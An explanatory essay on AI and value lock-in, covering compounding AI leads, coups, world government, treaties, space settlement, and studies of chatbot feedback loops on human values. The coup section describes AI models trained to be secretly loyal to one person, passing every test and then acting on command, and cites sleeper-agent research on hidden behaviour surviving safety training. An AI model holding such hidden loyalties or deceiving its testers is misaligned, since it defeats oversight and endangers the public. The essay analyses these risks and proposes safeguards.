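### A lead that keeps growing

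Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same pace, but one started six months later. If their systems' abilities double every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Now suppose AI does the research, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three. After 18 months the leader is twice as capable. After 22 and a half months it is almost five times as capable, although the rival is still six months behind.

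MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that growth of this kind could turn even a small lead into a decisive one, so he expects one country or group of allies to become far more powerful than all the others.

But progress can't keep accelerating forever. When the leader reaches some limit, the rival will reach it six months later, and the lead will disappear unless the leader has used it by then. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, suggests that a leader with enough time could buy up chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

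Rivals can also steal the technology behind a lead. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Soviet spies helped to end it. A trained AI model is a file, so it might be even easier to steal than a bomb design. The Americans also never used their monopoly to rule the world. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an AI model, unlike a bomb, might help its owner design a better one.

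The lead in AI has already passed from one company to another. Davidson and colleagues report that by April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. They expect fewer companies to keep up as training becomes more expensive. The gaps between companies may be larger than these scores suggest, because companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. The scores are also weak evidence of what would happen once AI did most of the research.

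Countries that fell behind could join forces against the leader. European states formed one coalition after another against Napoleon until they beat him. A modern coalition could pool its chips, refuse to sell the leader parts for making chips, or threaten the leader's data centres. But beating Napoleon took more than a decade. In the example above, the lead grows from double to almost fivefold in less than five months, so a coalition would probably have to form before anyone was sure it was needed.

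### Seizing a state without supporters

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need and let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. The plotters wouldn't have to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

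A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If the designers never specified whether the law overrides his orders, the robots might help him stay in office illegally. This is most likely during a war or a crisis, when an army has little time to test them.

The head of an AI company could seize power less visibly. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him and order them to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then make their successors loyal to him too. If the army eventually bought drones that run on one of these models, the drones would pass every test, then surround the presidential palace when he told them to. Alternatively, someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize robots that other people had built.

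The sleeper-agent experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but Davidson and colleagues, writing in 2025, considered such deception basic and easy to discover. They expect detection to improve too. The danger is that the company with the best AI might also be the only one able to inspect it properly.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies meant to make a coup require more accomplices. An army could buy its AI from several suppliers, so that corrupting one company would not be enough. Governments could bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and several independent groups could have access to the most capable models. Davidson and colleagues believe such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. Powerful people have a selfish reason to agree to these measures, because they can't be sure they would be the ones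 to seize power.

The leader of a successful coup might not stay in charge, because the AI systems that helped him could remove him if they were misaligned. He would also control only one country unless it was already far ahead of the rest in AI, so a coup alone would probably not lock in values for the whole world.

A dictator's values would probably be worse than most people's. MacAskill thinks people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him, so he is less likely to notice when he is wrong.

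### A government for the whole world

Governments could also create a dominant institution by agreement. Finnveden and colleagues note that China already governs nearly a fifth of humanity, so size alone is not an obvious barrier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, which would remove one of the main causes of past collapses.

A government with loyal AI systems in every essential job would still have to prevent a rebellion, but strikes couldn't hurt it, and it could let people read and say almost anything. It would mainly need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving for space to found their own civilisation. It could still hold elections, using its power to block violent change while voters kept the right to replace its leaders and laws.

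The most extreme method Finnveden and colleagues consider is replacing the whole population with loyal AI systems. A less extreme one, though still probably far more than stability requires, is assigning an AI system to watch each person day and night. They cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for hardware that probably matches or exceeds the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, or six times the world's average income. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost about 6 per cent of that income. At past rates of decline, prices would take between 8 and 26 years to fall that far.

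Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about hacking. If a single government ran the whole world on similar software, one flaw could bring down everything at once, which is much less likely in a world of many different systems. Finnveden and colleagues also consider getting countries to agree a significantly larger obstacle than the economic cost. A strong country has little reason to join a government it can't control, and weaker countries could reasonably fear that the strong would run it.

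### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries might get some of the same stability from treaties. The usual difficulty is that a promise may later stop suiting the stronger side.

Suppose two equally strong countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both would rather split the 100 evenly. But one country's AI is improving faster, and in ten years that country will have a three-quarters chance of winning. It could then expect 60 from a war and would accept nothing less in a negotiation. That would leave the other country with at most 40, which is what it can expect from attacking now. The country with the faster-improving AI would gladly promise an even split to avoid war, but the other has no reason to believe it will keep the promise.

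If both armies consisted of AI systems loyal to the treaty, neither government could order an attack that broke it. The two countries could then agree on 50 each and expect the agreement to last. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals with different values could go further and jointly build AI systems that pursue a compromise between those values, and give the systems enough weapons to enforce it.

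Each side would have to check that the other's AI was loyal to the treaty. This is the same problem as finding loyalties that a company has hidden in its AI, but here the developer is a foreign government with its own experts and secret laboratories. Each side would also have to rule out hidden factories in the other's country and let foreigners closely inspect its own most sensitive systems. MacAskill thinks such checks are possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which they can't reliably do today. A treaty between two countries also wouldn't protect either of them from a third.

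### When there is nothing left to invent

A stable balance of power can collapse when somebody invents a new weapon. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls. Inventions can also destabilise a government from within, as the printing press did by spreading Protestantism.

Rulers would no longer have to fear disruptive inventions at technological maturity, when essentially every important technology already exists. MacAskill adds that change should slow well before then as discoveries become rarer. Finnveden and colleagues think inventions would lose most of their power to disrupt a dominant institution even earlier, because the institution could adopt them too and its opponents would start from too far behind.

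Better technology would also protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the risk that one will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts are dangerous mostly because their dust can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. AI systems running on nuclear power would need neither sunlight nor harvests, so they could keep operating until the dust cleared.

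Nobody knows how far away technological maturity is, and a society that believed it had reached it could be wrong. A mature society would also have the most destructive weapons possible. Its stability would depend on whether those weapons made attack easier than defence.

If defence were easier than attack, it could stay easier indefinitely, because nobody would invent a new way to overcome it. Each power could keep what it had, even against much stronger neighbours, and borders might last as long as the powers themselves. If attack were easier, war could continue until one side had won everything or nobody was left. So we can't tell from technological maturity alone whether the world would have one ruler or many.

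### Who gets the stars?

A permanent advantage for defenders would matter most in space, where almost all of the resources are. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that launch rock and metal into orbit, where other machines turn the material into solar collectors. Each batch of material takes five years to process and place, and the new collectors then beam power back to speed up the mining. After 31 years, Mercury is gone and the collectors surround the Sun.

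The collectors then power launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, that fire the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and anything else from the material it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Most of the probe's mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival.

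| How the probe slows down | Mass at launch | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect enough solar energy for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50 per cent | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 per cent | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99 per cent | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99 per cent | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

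A probe without a rocket would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, so it could be used only for very distant galaxies. With 500-tonne replicators, the heaviest that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, collecting the energy would take between 754 and 11,400 years. A second wave of probes could go to the stars of our own galaxy on a similar timescale. These stars outnumber the reachable galaxies, but the probes sent to them could travel much more slowly.

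The energy is small only for a civilisation that has already surrounded its star. Launching one 15-tonne fusion probe would take about 17 years of the world's current electricity production. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If space contained ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the small group of galaxies nearest to us. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also warns that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could dramatically alter these conclusions.

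Before anyone sends the probes, somebody may have to decide who gets which stars. If stars belong to whoever reaches them first, most will go to whoever can launch first. If governments hold an auction, a country with 60 per cent of the world's wealth could buy about 60 per cent of the stars. Its economic lead might last only twenty years, but if nobody could take the stars away, its heirs could own them for billions of years. MacAskill points out that even a carefully reasoned rule could do permanent damage if the reasoning was wrong. Owners could later trade or give stars away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first allocation.

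### Could anyone take a star by force?

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has published an argument that defenders would win a war between galaxies. The argument assumes that each side controls a whole galaxy, has nothing useful left to invent, and can't travel faster than light. An attacker in a neighbouring galaxy 2.5 million light years away would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a space habitat that kept changing course.

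Missiles could correct their aim on the way. But a defender who saw the launch of a missile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would have more than 250,000 years to prepare, and could push it off course with much less energy than the attacker had put into it. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would make it easy to see, and would then have to fight a defender with the industry of a whole galaxy.

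MacAskill's argument also requires defenders to win between neighbouring stars, which is much less certain. A missile sent at the same speed from the nearest star would give us less than six months' warning. An attacker there would see our position as it was only four years ago. Defenders could still scatter into moving habitats, but they would collect less energy than if they stayed close to the star. The advantage of defence also depends on preparation, and new settlers would have had little time to prepare.

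People might also change their values after settling other star systems. Robin Hanson has argued that if civilisations spread in many short hops, selection will favour colonies that expand fastest and use up resources as they go. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes could travel directly from a few starting points to nearly every star, so there would be only two or three generations of replicators and little time for selection. Finnveden and colleagues think expeditions with stable values could agree in advance on a procedure for resolving any differences that arose.

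However, if a million colonies each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning the original values, about a thousand would do so. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so no central authority could supervise them all. If defence were easier than attack, the advantage that protected the original values from outsiders would also protect the breakaway colonies from being reconquered. Those colonies would probably remain a small minority, though, because they couldn't conquer their neighbours either.

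A dominant power could try to stop groups from settling space beyond its control by sending its own machines everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would do nothing except stop unauthorised settlement. The power would have to act early, because a group that left at close to the speed of light might be impossible to catch. Once its probes were in place, it might not need to worry about people leaving.

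Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilisations the main exception, because they might already be stronger than us when we meet them. But in models they cite, first contact is probably billions of years away, even assuming aliens are fairly common. So aliens are a serious problem for a claim about trillions of years, but not for one about the next few million.

### From ten years to forever

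A ruler could start with temporary power and extend it until it became permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can expect to stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He gives no probabilities, but some invented ones show what the argument requires. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of never losing it is:

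0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

| Chance of losing power in the first period | Chance in each later period | Chance of keeping power forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | half the previous period's | 81 per cent |
| 50 per cent | half the previous period's | 29 per cent |
| 10 per cent | nine-tenths of the previous period's | 36 per cent |
| 10 per cent | still 10 per cent | 0 |

If rulers face a 10 per cent risk of losing control in each period, they will almost surely lose it eventually, but they could still keep it for a very long time. If each period is twice as long as the one before, starting from ten years, they have about a one in six chance of lasting a million years. If every period lasts ten years, they have practically no chance of lasting a thousand years.

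In the 81 per cent case, almost nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first 70 years, so opponents would have to succeed early. Sandberg's study of dictators gives some support to the idea that risk falls over time, but in his data the risk later rose again, partly because the dictators aged. AI could remove that cause, but the risk might still rise if officials grew careless or opponents learned from each failed revolt.

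Leaders might take the first steps without planning to rule forever. If AI made history move ten times faster, a constitution that now has an even chance of lasting 19 years would have the same chance of lasting about two. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people in power might then need much more stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Once they had paid for inspectors and for AI systems that enforced international agreements, making these arrangements last a thousand years might cost little more.

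MacAskill accepts that some rulers, even a world dictator, might give up power or spend a long time reconsidering their values. But he thinks many would not, because power helps people protect whatever they value. Rulers have often tried hard to destroy rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

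People who want to keep the future open may also need to entrench something. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that first makes itself safe from attack, then spends hundreds of years discussing what it values. Its members might slowly become so sure of their answers that they would never change them, without giving up the choice at any single moment. In its first decades, outsiders would find it hard to tell such a society from one whose rulers only wanted to stay in power, because both would begin by making sure nobody could overthrow them.

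## Are AI systems already holding human values in place?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and these conversations could slow changes in values without anyone intending it. Language models learn from what people write. They answer people's questions and help them write, and later models learn from the resulting text. A view that is common in the training data may reach more users, who repeat it in their writing and make it more common still.

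Suppose 60 per cent of people take one side of a moral question, and every model gives the majority view. If a tenth of the people who still disagree change their minds with each new model, the majority grows to 64 per cent after one model and 86 per cent after ten. These figures are invented, and real models often present several views. But a loop like this would make it hard for any new moral idea to spread, because new ideas start with few supporters, as the campaign against the slave trade did.

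*The Lock-in Hypothesis* studies how the loop could run through one model that a whole population shares, while Tomašev and colleagues study how it could run through personal assistants that each learn one user's values.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is about a question of fact. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, with random errors, and also hears the AI's current estimate, which combines what everyone tells it.

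People treat the AI as an independent source, but part of what it tells a user is their own earlier opinion, so they become more confident for no good reason. They then report their new confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let *h* be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and *k* the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much. With *n* people, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if:

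*n* × *h* × *k* > 1

If the product is 1.1, old evidence gains about 10 per cent in weight every time it goes from people to the AI and back. After a hundred round trips, it has nearly 14,000 times the weight it should. New measurements have too little weight by comparison, so the errors in the earliest ones are never corrected. If the product is below 1, the repeated evidence loses weight with each round trip and the group finds the right answer.

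For a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, and an AI can have millions of users. But the result depends on the AI counting a million repeated opinions as independent evidence. If it gave each of *n* people a weight of 1/*n*, the product would be *k*, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross the threshold. The paper notes that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that AI doesn't get from human opinions also work against this effect.

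Moral questions may be more vulnerable than factual ones, because nobody can measure the right answer. The researchers simulated how opinions might move by having GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people. The characters started with views on four topics, taken from an online debating forum. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the characters consulted an "authority", played by the same model with access to everyone's views. In one simulation, opinions began in two opposing camps and ended 200 rounds later in a single tight cluster. Opinions on all four topics ended near one extreme or the other, and eight runs gave similar results.

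This shows that the loop can work when the participants are easily led, but it is weak evidence about people. All 100 characters were copies of one model, the researchers had told it how much to trust the authority, and nothing happened in the characters' world to give them a reason to disagree.

### A year of real conversations

The researchers also looked for the loop in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through another website over a year. They removed almost 98,000 conversations that appeared to be automated. They then used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts, which they arranged in a tree with general subjects at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages tended to be. It ran from 0, if all the concepts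 were identical, to 1, if they were all unrelated. The main tests used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

If the loop was working, diversity should have fallen over the year. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model.

The second test used the dates when the website switched to a new model version. A new version may have learned from more recent users, so a switch could speed up the loss of diversity. The researchers looked for a sudden change in the trend in diversity at each switch, because most other influences change gradually. By the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. The evidence is weakest for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, because its effect was not statistically significant by three other measures, and by a fourth diversity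 seemed to rise.

The researchers then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences in language, length of conversation and several other factors. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, an association at least that strong would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

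The drops may have other causes. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or something else may have happened around the same dates. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might also refuse certain topics, or answer so well that people ask fewer follow-up questions, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations, although the researchers argue that similar conversations elsewhere would have the same effect.

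An even bigger limitation is that the data track which concepts people mention, not their opinions about them. People who argue for and against the death penalty mention many of the same concepts, so people could talk about fewer subjects while disagreeing more than ever. The data are early evidence that new models change what people discuss, but they don't show that anyone's values stopped changing. The researchers suggest that AI companies could test this much better by randomly assigning users to different versions.

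### An assistant that remembers who you were

A personal assistant could slow change in a different way, by basing its advice on what each user valued in the past. For example, an assistant might learn over several years that a man puts his career before his family. If it keeps recommending jobs with long hours after his daughter is born, its advice could make him slower to change his priorities.

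The Google DeepMind model by Tomašev and colleagues represents this with three variables. Each is a position in a space of possible values, which has 60 dimensions in most of the simulations:

- *V*, the values that a user holds now
- *M*, the assistant's model of those values
- *E*, the environment, meaning the values that would suit the user's present circumstances best

At each step, the assistant closes a fraction *l* of the gap between its model and the user's real values:

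change in *M* = *l*(*V* − *M*)

The user learns from experience at rate *w*, while the assistant pulls the user back toward its model with strength *a*. People are also drawn toward their neighbours' average values, with strength *s*, and explore a little at random:

change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *a*(*M* − *V*) + *s*(neighbours' average − *V*) + random exploration

Now take one user without neighbours or random exploration, and suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant both move at that speed too, each some distance behind. For the assistant to move at speed *v*, *l*(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so it trails the user by *v*/*l*. The assistant therefore holds the user back by *a* × *v*/*l* per step. The user must overcome this and still move at speed *v*:

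*w* × lag = *v* + *a* × *v*/*l*

lag = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*)

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result but write it as (*a* + *l*)*v*/(*lw*). Without an assistant the lag would be *v*/*w*, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + *a*/*l*. The table applies this to a person who would otherwise lag by ten years.

| Assistant's pull, *a* | Assistant's learning rate, *l* | Lag compared with having no assistant | Years behind |
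|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

The second row uses the default settings from the simulations, but nobody has measured *a* or *l* for a real assistant. In the last two rows, faster learning greatly reduces the problem. But users may not notice that an assistant has fallen behind, especially if it flatters them. In the model, users keep an assistant as long as its picture of their values is close to their current values, even if those values no longer suit their lives.

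A person who is 50 years behind still changes as quickly as everyone else, but later. If circumstances stop changing, the user and the assistant both catch up completely, no matter how strong the pull is. After one sudden change, a user with the settings in the third row would need about 250 steps to close 90% of the gap, compared with 46 without an assistant.

Some extensions of the model make the slowdown worse. If institutions partly follow what people already believe, people who lag behind also slow the institutions. Suppose institutions move toward public opinion at the same rate as people learn from experience. Without assistants, society would then change at half the speed it would if institutions did not follow public opinion. With the settings in the third row, it would change at a sixth of that speed.

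Well-connected people can also spread the delay. If 10 per cent of users have assistants with outdated models, a population whose social ties are random tracks its circumstances about 10 per cent less well. The loss is much larger if a few people have most of the connections and they are the ones with outdated assistants. A popular preacher or broadcaster might therefore add more to the delay than thousands of ordinary users.

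The slowdown is most severe if people also learn about the world through their assistants. If the assistant's model filtered nine-tenths of what a user learned from experience, the settings in the third row would make the lag 59 times as long as without an assistant. The lag grows without limit as the filtered share approaches 100 per cent. That comes close to permanent lock-in, but it would happen only if people learned almost nothing from their own lives.

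Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats every change in *E* as one that people should follow. A slow response could be good if a society were turning against human rights. The people in their model also never have children or die, so they think it is reasonable only over periods shorter than a generation.

### How long does persuasion last?

This model assumes the assistant's pull, but experiments show that AI can change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, almost 7,000 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The humans included professional fundraisers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

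People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Having the same AI coach the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on how many factual claims a conversation contained than on how many were true.

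The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but that effect had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect on people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

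Smaller influences could add up if people encounter them every day. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes moved toward that side, mostly without their noticing. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias didn't help. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions could influence even people who ignored them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found similar shifts on four public issues in people who read AI summaries above or among their search results.

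*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested part of the loop directly. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI made people's own judgements more biased.

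These experiments show that AI influences people, but that influence can speed up change as easily as slow it down. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even though such beliefs are notoriously hard to change. Belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also describes AI reversing people's stereotypes as well as strengthening them.

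### Does everyone start to sound alike?

For AI to hold a society's values in place, it would probably have to reduce the variety of ideas from which new values come. *Technohybridism* (2026) reviews several experiments that found such a reduction in people's writing. In one, help from a language model made writers' essays more alike. In another, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had been given ideas by AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another. In a third, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

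*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated AI. The writers had spent much of their effort judging and developing the AI's proposals instead of searching their memories for something to say. If millions of people start from the same few proposals, they will tend to write similar texts.

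Language models may offer less variety than their users want. Tomašev and colleagues cite a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the answers of different models.

However, as *Technohybridism* points out, most of the experiments covered single sessions or limited groups of people. People who write similar essays may still hold different convictions, since someone can accept a suggested sentence to save time. The effect may also depend on how people use AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) distinguishes a student who pastes in an essay and asks for a better one from a student who asks for help with the structure of an argument. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to more ideas than a single general one. The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo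 users suggests that people also use chatbots to explore new subjects.

### Values that companies write down

A company can also give its models its own values. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model by adding a fixed set of developer values, *C*, that pulls on every assistant. Each assistant's model then settles somewhere between its user's values and *C*, so it keeps pulling the user toward *C*.

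Suppose one community's circumstances favour values at +1 on some scale, another's favour −1, and the developer's values are at 0. Without AI or contact with each other, the communities would settle at +1 and −1. If the assistants have the settings in the third row of the table and give *C* as much weight as their users' values, the communities settle at +⅓ and −⅓. Two-thirds of the difference between them disappears, even though their members never meet. The pull of a person's own past fades once circumstances stop changing, but the assistants' pull lasts as long as people use them and the developer keeps the same *C*.

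The real counterparts of *C* are documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both set out broad goals, prohibitions, ways to resolve conflicts between instructions, and traits the models should have, such as honesty and curiosity. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the results. Such a document can therefore affect the answers given to users who have never heard of it.

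In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic weighs firm rules against the model's judgement. Rules make behaviour predictable and easier to check, but they "fail to anticipate every situation". Tomašev and colleagues think a document that favours judgement should work better when circumstances change. By the same reasoning, it may be harder to hold a model to one set of values for centuries if it has more freedom to interpret them.

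Neither company treats its text as final. Anthropic states in its constitution that it expects to revise the document, and the 2026 version replaced a much shorter list of principles. OpenAI released the Model Spec as a first draft in 2024 and has updated it several times since. So far, companies have revised these documents far more often than countries replace their constitutions.

But the companies decide when to revise them and what to change. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped choose the principles. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did just as well on standard tests. Public involvement therefore seems practical, but a company could still ignore the public later.

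Written principles don't fully determine a model's values. Most companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers. A 2023 study cited by Tomašev and colleagues found that this training moved models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. A company could revise its constitution every year without removing that bias.

### From slower change to no change

Of the two mathematical models, only the one in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* readily produces permanent beliefs, because it assumes that the same people go on trusting the same AI. An extension lets this trust vary slowly, provided it always stays above the threshold. A scandal that made people stop believing the AI for a few years could break the loop. In the basic Google DeepMind model, by contrast, values keep changing as long as circumstances do.

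A thousand years would also contain about 40 human generations and perhaps a thousand generations of AI models, if companies released one a year. If each new model had a 1 per cent chance of departing from the values of the one before, the chance of a thousand replacements without any departure would be about 1 in 23,000. To do much better, companies would have to preserve the values deliberately, for example by storing copies of the original model. Today's AI companies instead keep replacing their models, and rival companies' models don't have to share the same values.

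The feedback loop alone is therefore very unlikely to cause lock-in that lasts for millennia. It could still affect which values become permanent if somebody fixes them by other means. Suppose governments agree on a lasting constitution in 2100, and people's values would normally lag ten years behind their circumstances. If AI assistants had made that lag five times as long, the drafters would hold values suited to 2050 instead of 2090, and people might never get the chance to catch up.

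## Would competition or moral reflection change values anyway?

Even if people wrote their values into a lasting constitution in 2100, those values could later lose influence. Groups that cared more about growth might outcompete the ones that kept to the constitution. Or people might keep thinking about ethics, with help from much smarter AI, and conclude that the drafters were wrong. If either process is strong enough, what anyone writes down now matters much less.

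### Hanson on competition and drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two ways values could stop changing. In one, a power that never dies and never changes its mind takes over the world. In the other, groups compete without any of them taking over, and eventually the values best at surviving and spreading become the most common.

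He doubts the first, because immortality isn't enough to produce it. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any human, yet their values often change greatly. An immortal power also has to beat its rivals. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. The only route to a takeover he finds in the book is a single AI that quickly outgrows all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

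Hanson's point about changing values has weakened somewhat since 2022. Finnveden and colleagues rely on checking AI systems against stored originals rather than on immortality, and no firm or city could ever do that with its founders. Hanson's doubt about the takeover still stands, because their argument assumes that somebody is already dominant.

Hanson has since argued in *Our Big Oops* that human values are already drifting. Three hundred years ago, he writes, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and any that adopted harmful habits were soon replaced by their neighbours. Today a single elite culture spans the world. Activists change its norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures rarely die because of peace and wealth. He thinks falling birth rates are the most plausible sign that the drift is doing harm.

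Selection still acts mainly through fertility. Insular religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years, and at that rate a group of two million would pass 8 billion in about 240 years. Hanson expects such groups to inherit the world, become rich and peaceful, and then start drifting too. But this growth would require their descendants to keep the same way of life for about ten generations, and it is far too slow to have much effect if AGI arrives within decades.

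AI could speed up selection, though Hanson thinks it would do so only if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures. If an owner ran a million copies of one model and reset them whenever they strayed, selection would have very little variation to act on. In *the end of culture*, he suggests that drift might end soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy, because capitalism already runs most of the AI world. For humans, he favours more competent governments that deliberately steer culture toward long-run survival. Such a government could presumably steer culture toward other goals too, so his remedy would make the kind of power he doubted in 2022 more feasible.

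Competition might also favor particular values. In *Weak point in most important century*, Karnofsky suggests that endless military rivalry could fill the galaxy with ambitious, aggressive beings that do little except acquire resources. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replies to Hanson that AI cultures would reshape the markets that select them, so the standard for success would keep changing. On either view, a constitution from our century would be unlikely to survive.

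### The cost of having values

Values affect who wins mostly when rivals start out roughly equal. Finnveden and colleagues think that a coalition with most of the world's power, and as many obedient AI systems as it wants, could hold almost any values and still stay ahead.

Obedient AI also reduces the competitive disadvantage of holding most values. Suppose one country wants to fill the galaxy with temples and another wants to fill it with forests. For the first few centuries, both would do best to build power stations, factories and weapons. If their AI systems were equally good at this whatever the final goal, neither goal would give its country an advantage. Competition would work only against values that hold a country back early on, such as a weekly day of rest for AI workers or a refusal to use a dangerous technology.

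A coalition whose values slow its growth can't rely on its lead alone, because a rival that grows even slightly faster will eventually catch up. A sect with 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth that grew by 3 per cent a year would catch up with a coalition growing by 2 per cent after about 700 years. To stay ahead, the coalition would have to restrict the sect or copy it. It would also have to stay united, because its members could compete for influence within it.

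Competition would therefore probably change values, as Hanson argues, if several powers stayed roughly equal, conquest remained profitable and new values kept appearing. Values could probably last, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, if one power were far ahead, had obedient AI and were willing to hold others back. They could also last in a world of several powers that couldn't conquer one another.

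### Would everyone come to agree?

A power with no rivals could still change its values through moral reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually find out what makes a future good and want to create such a future. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a dictator would probably do so under the right conditions.

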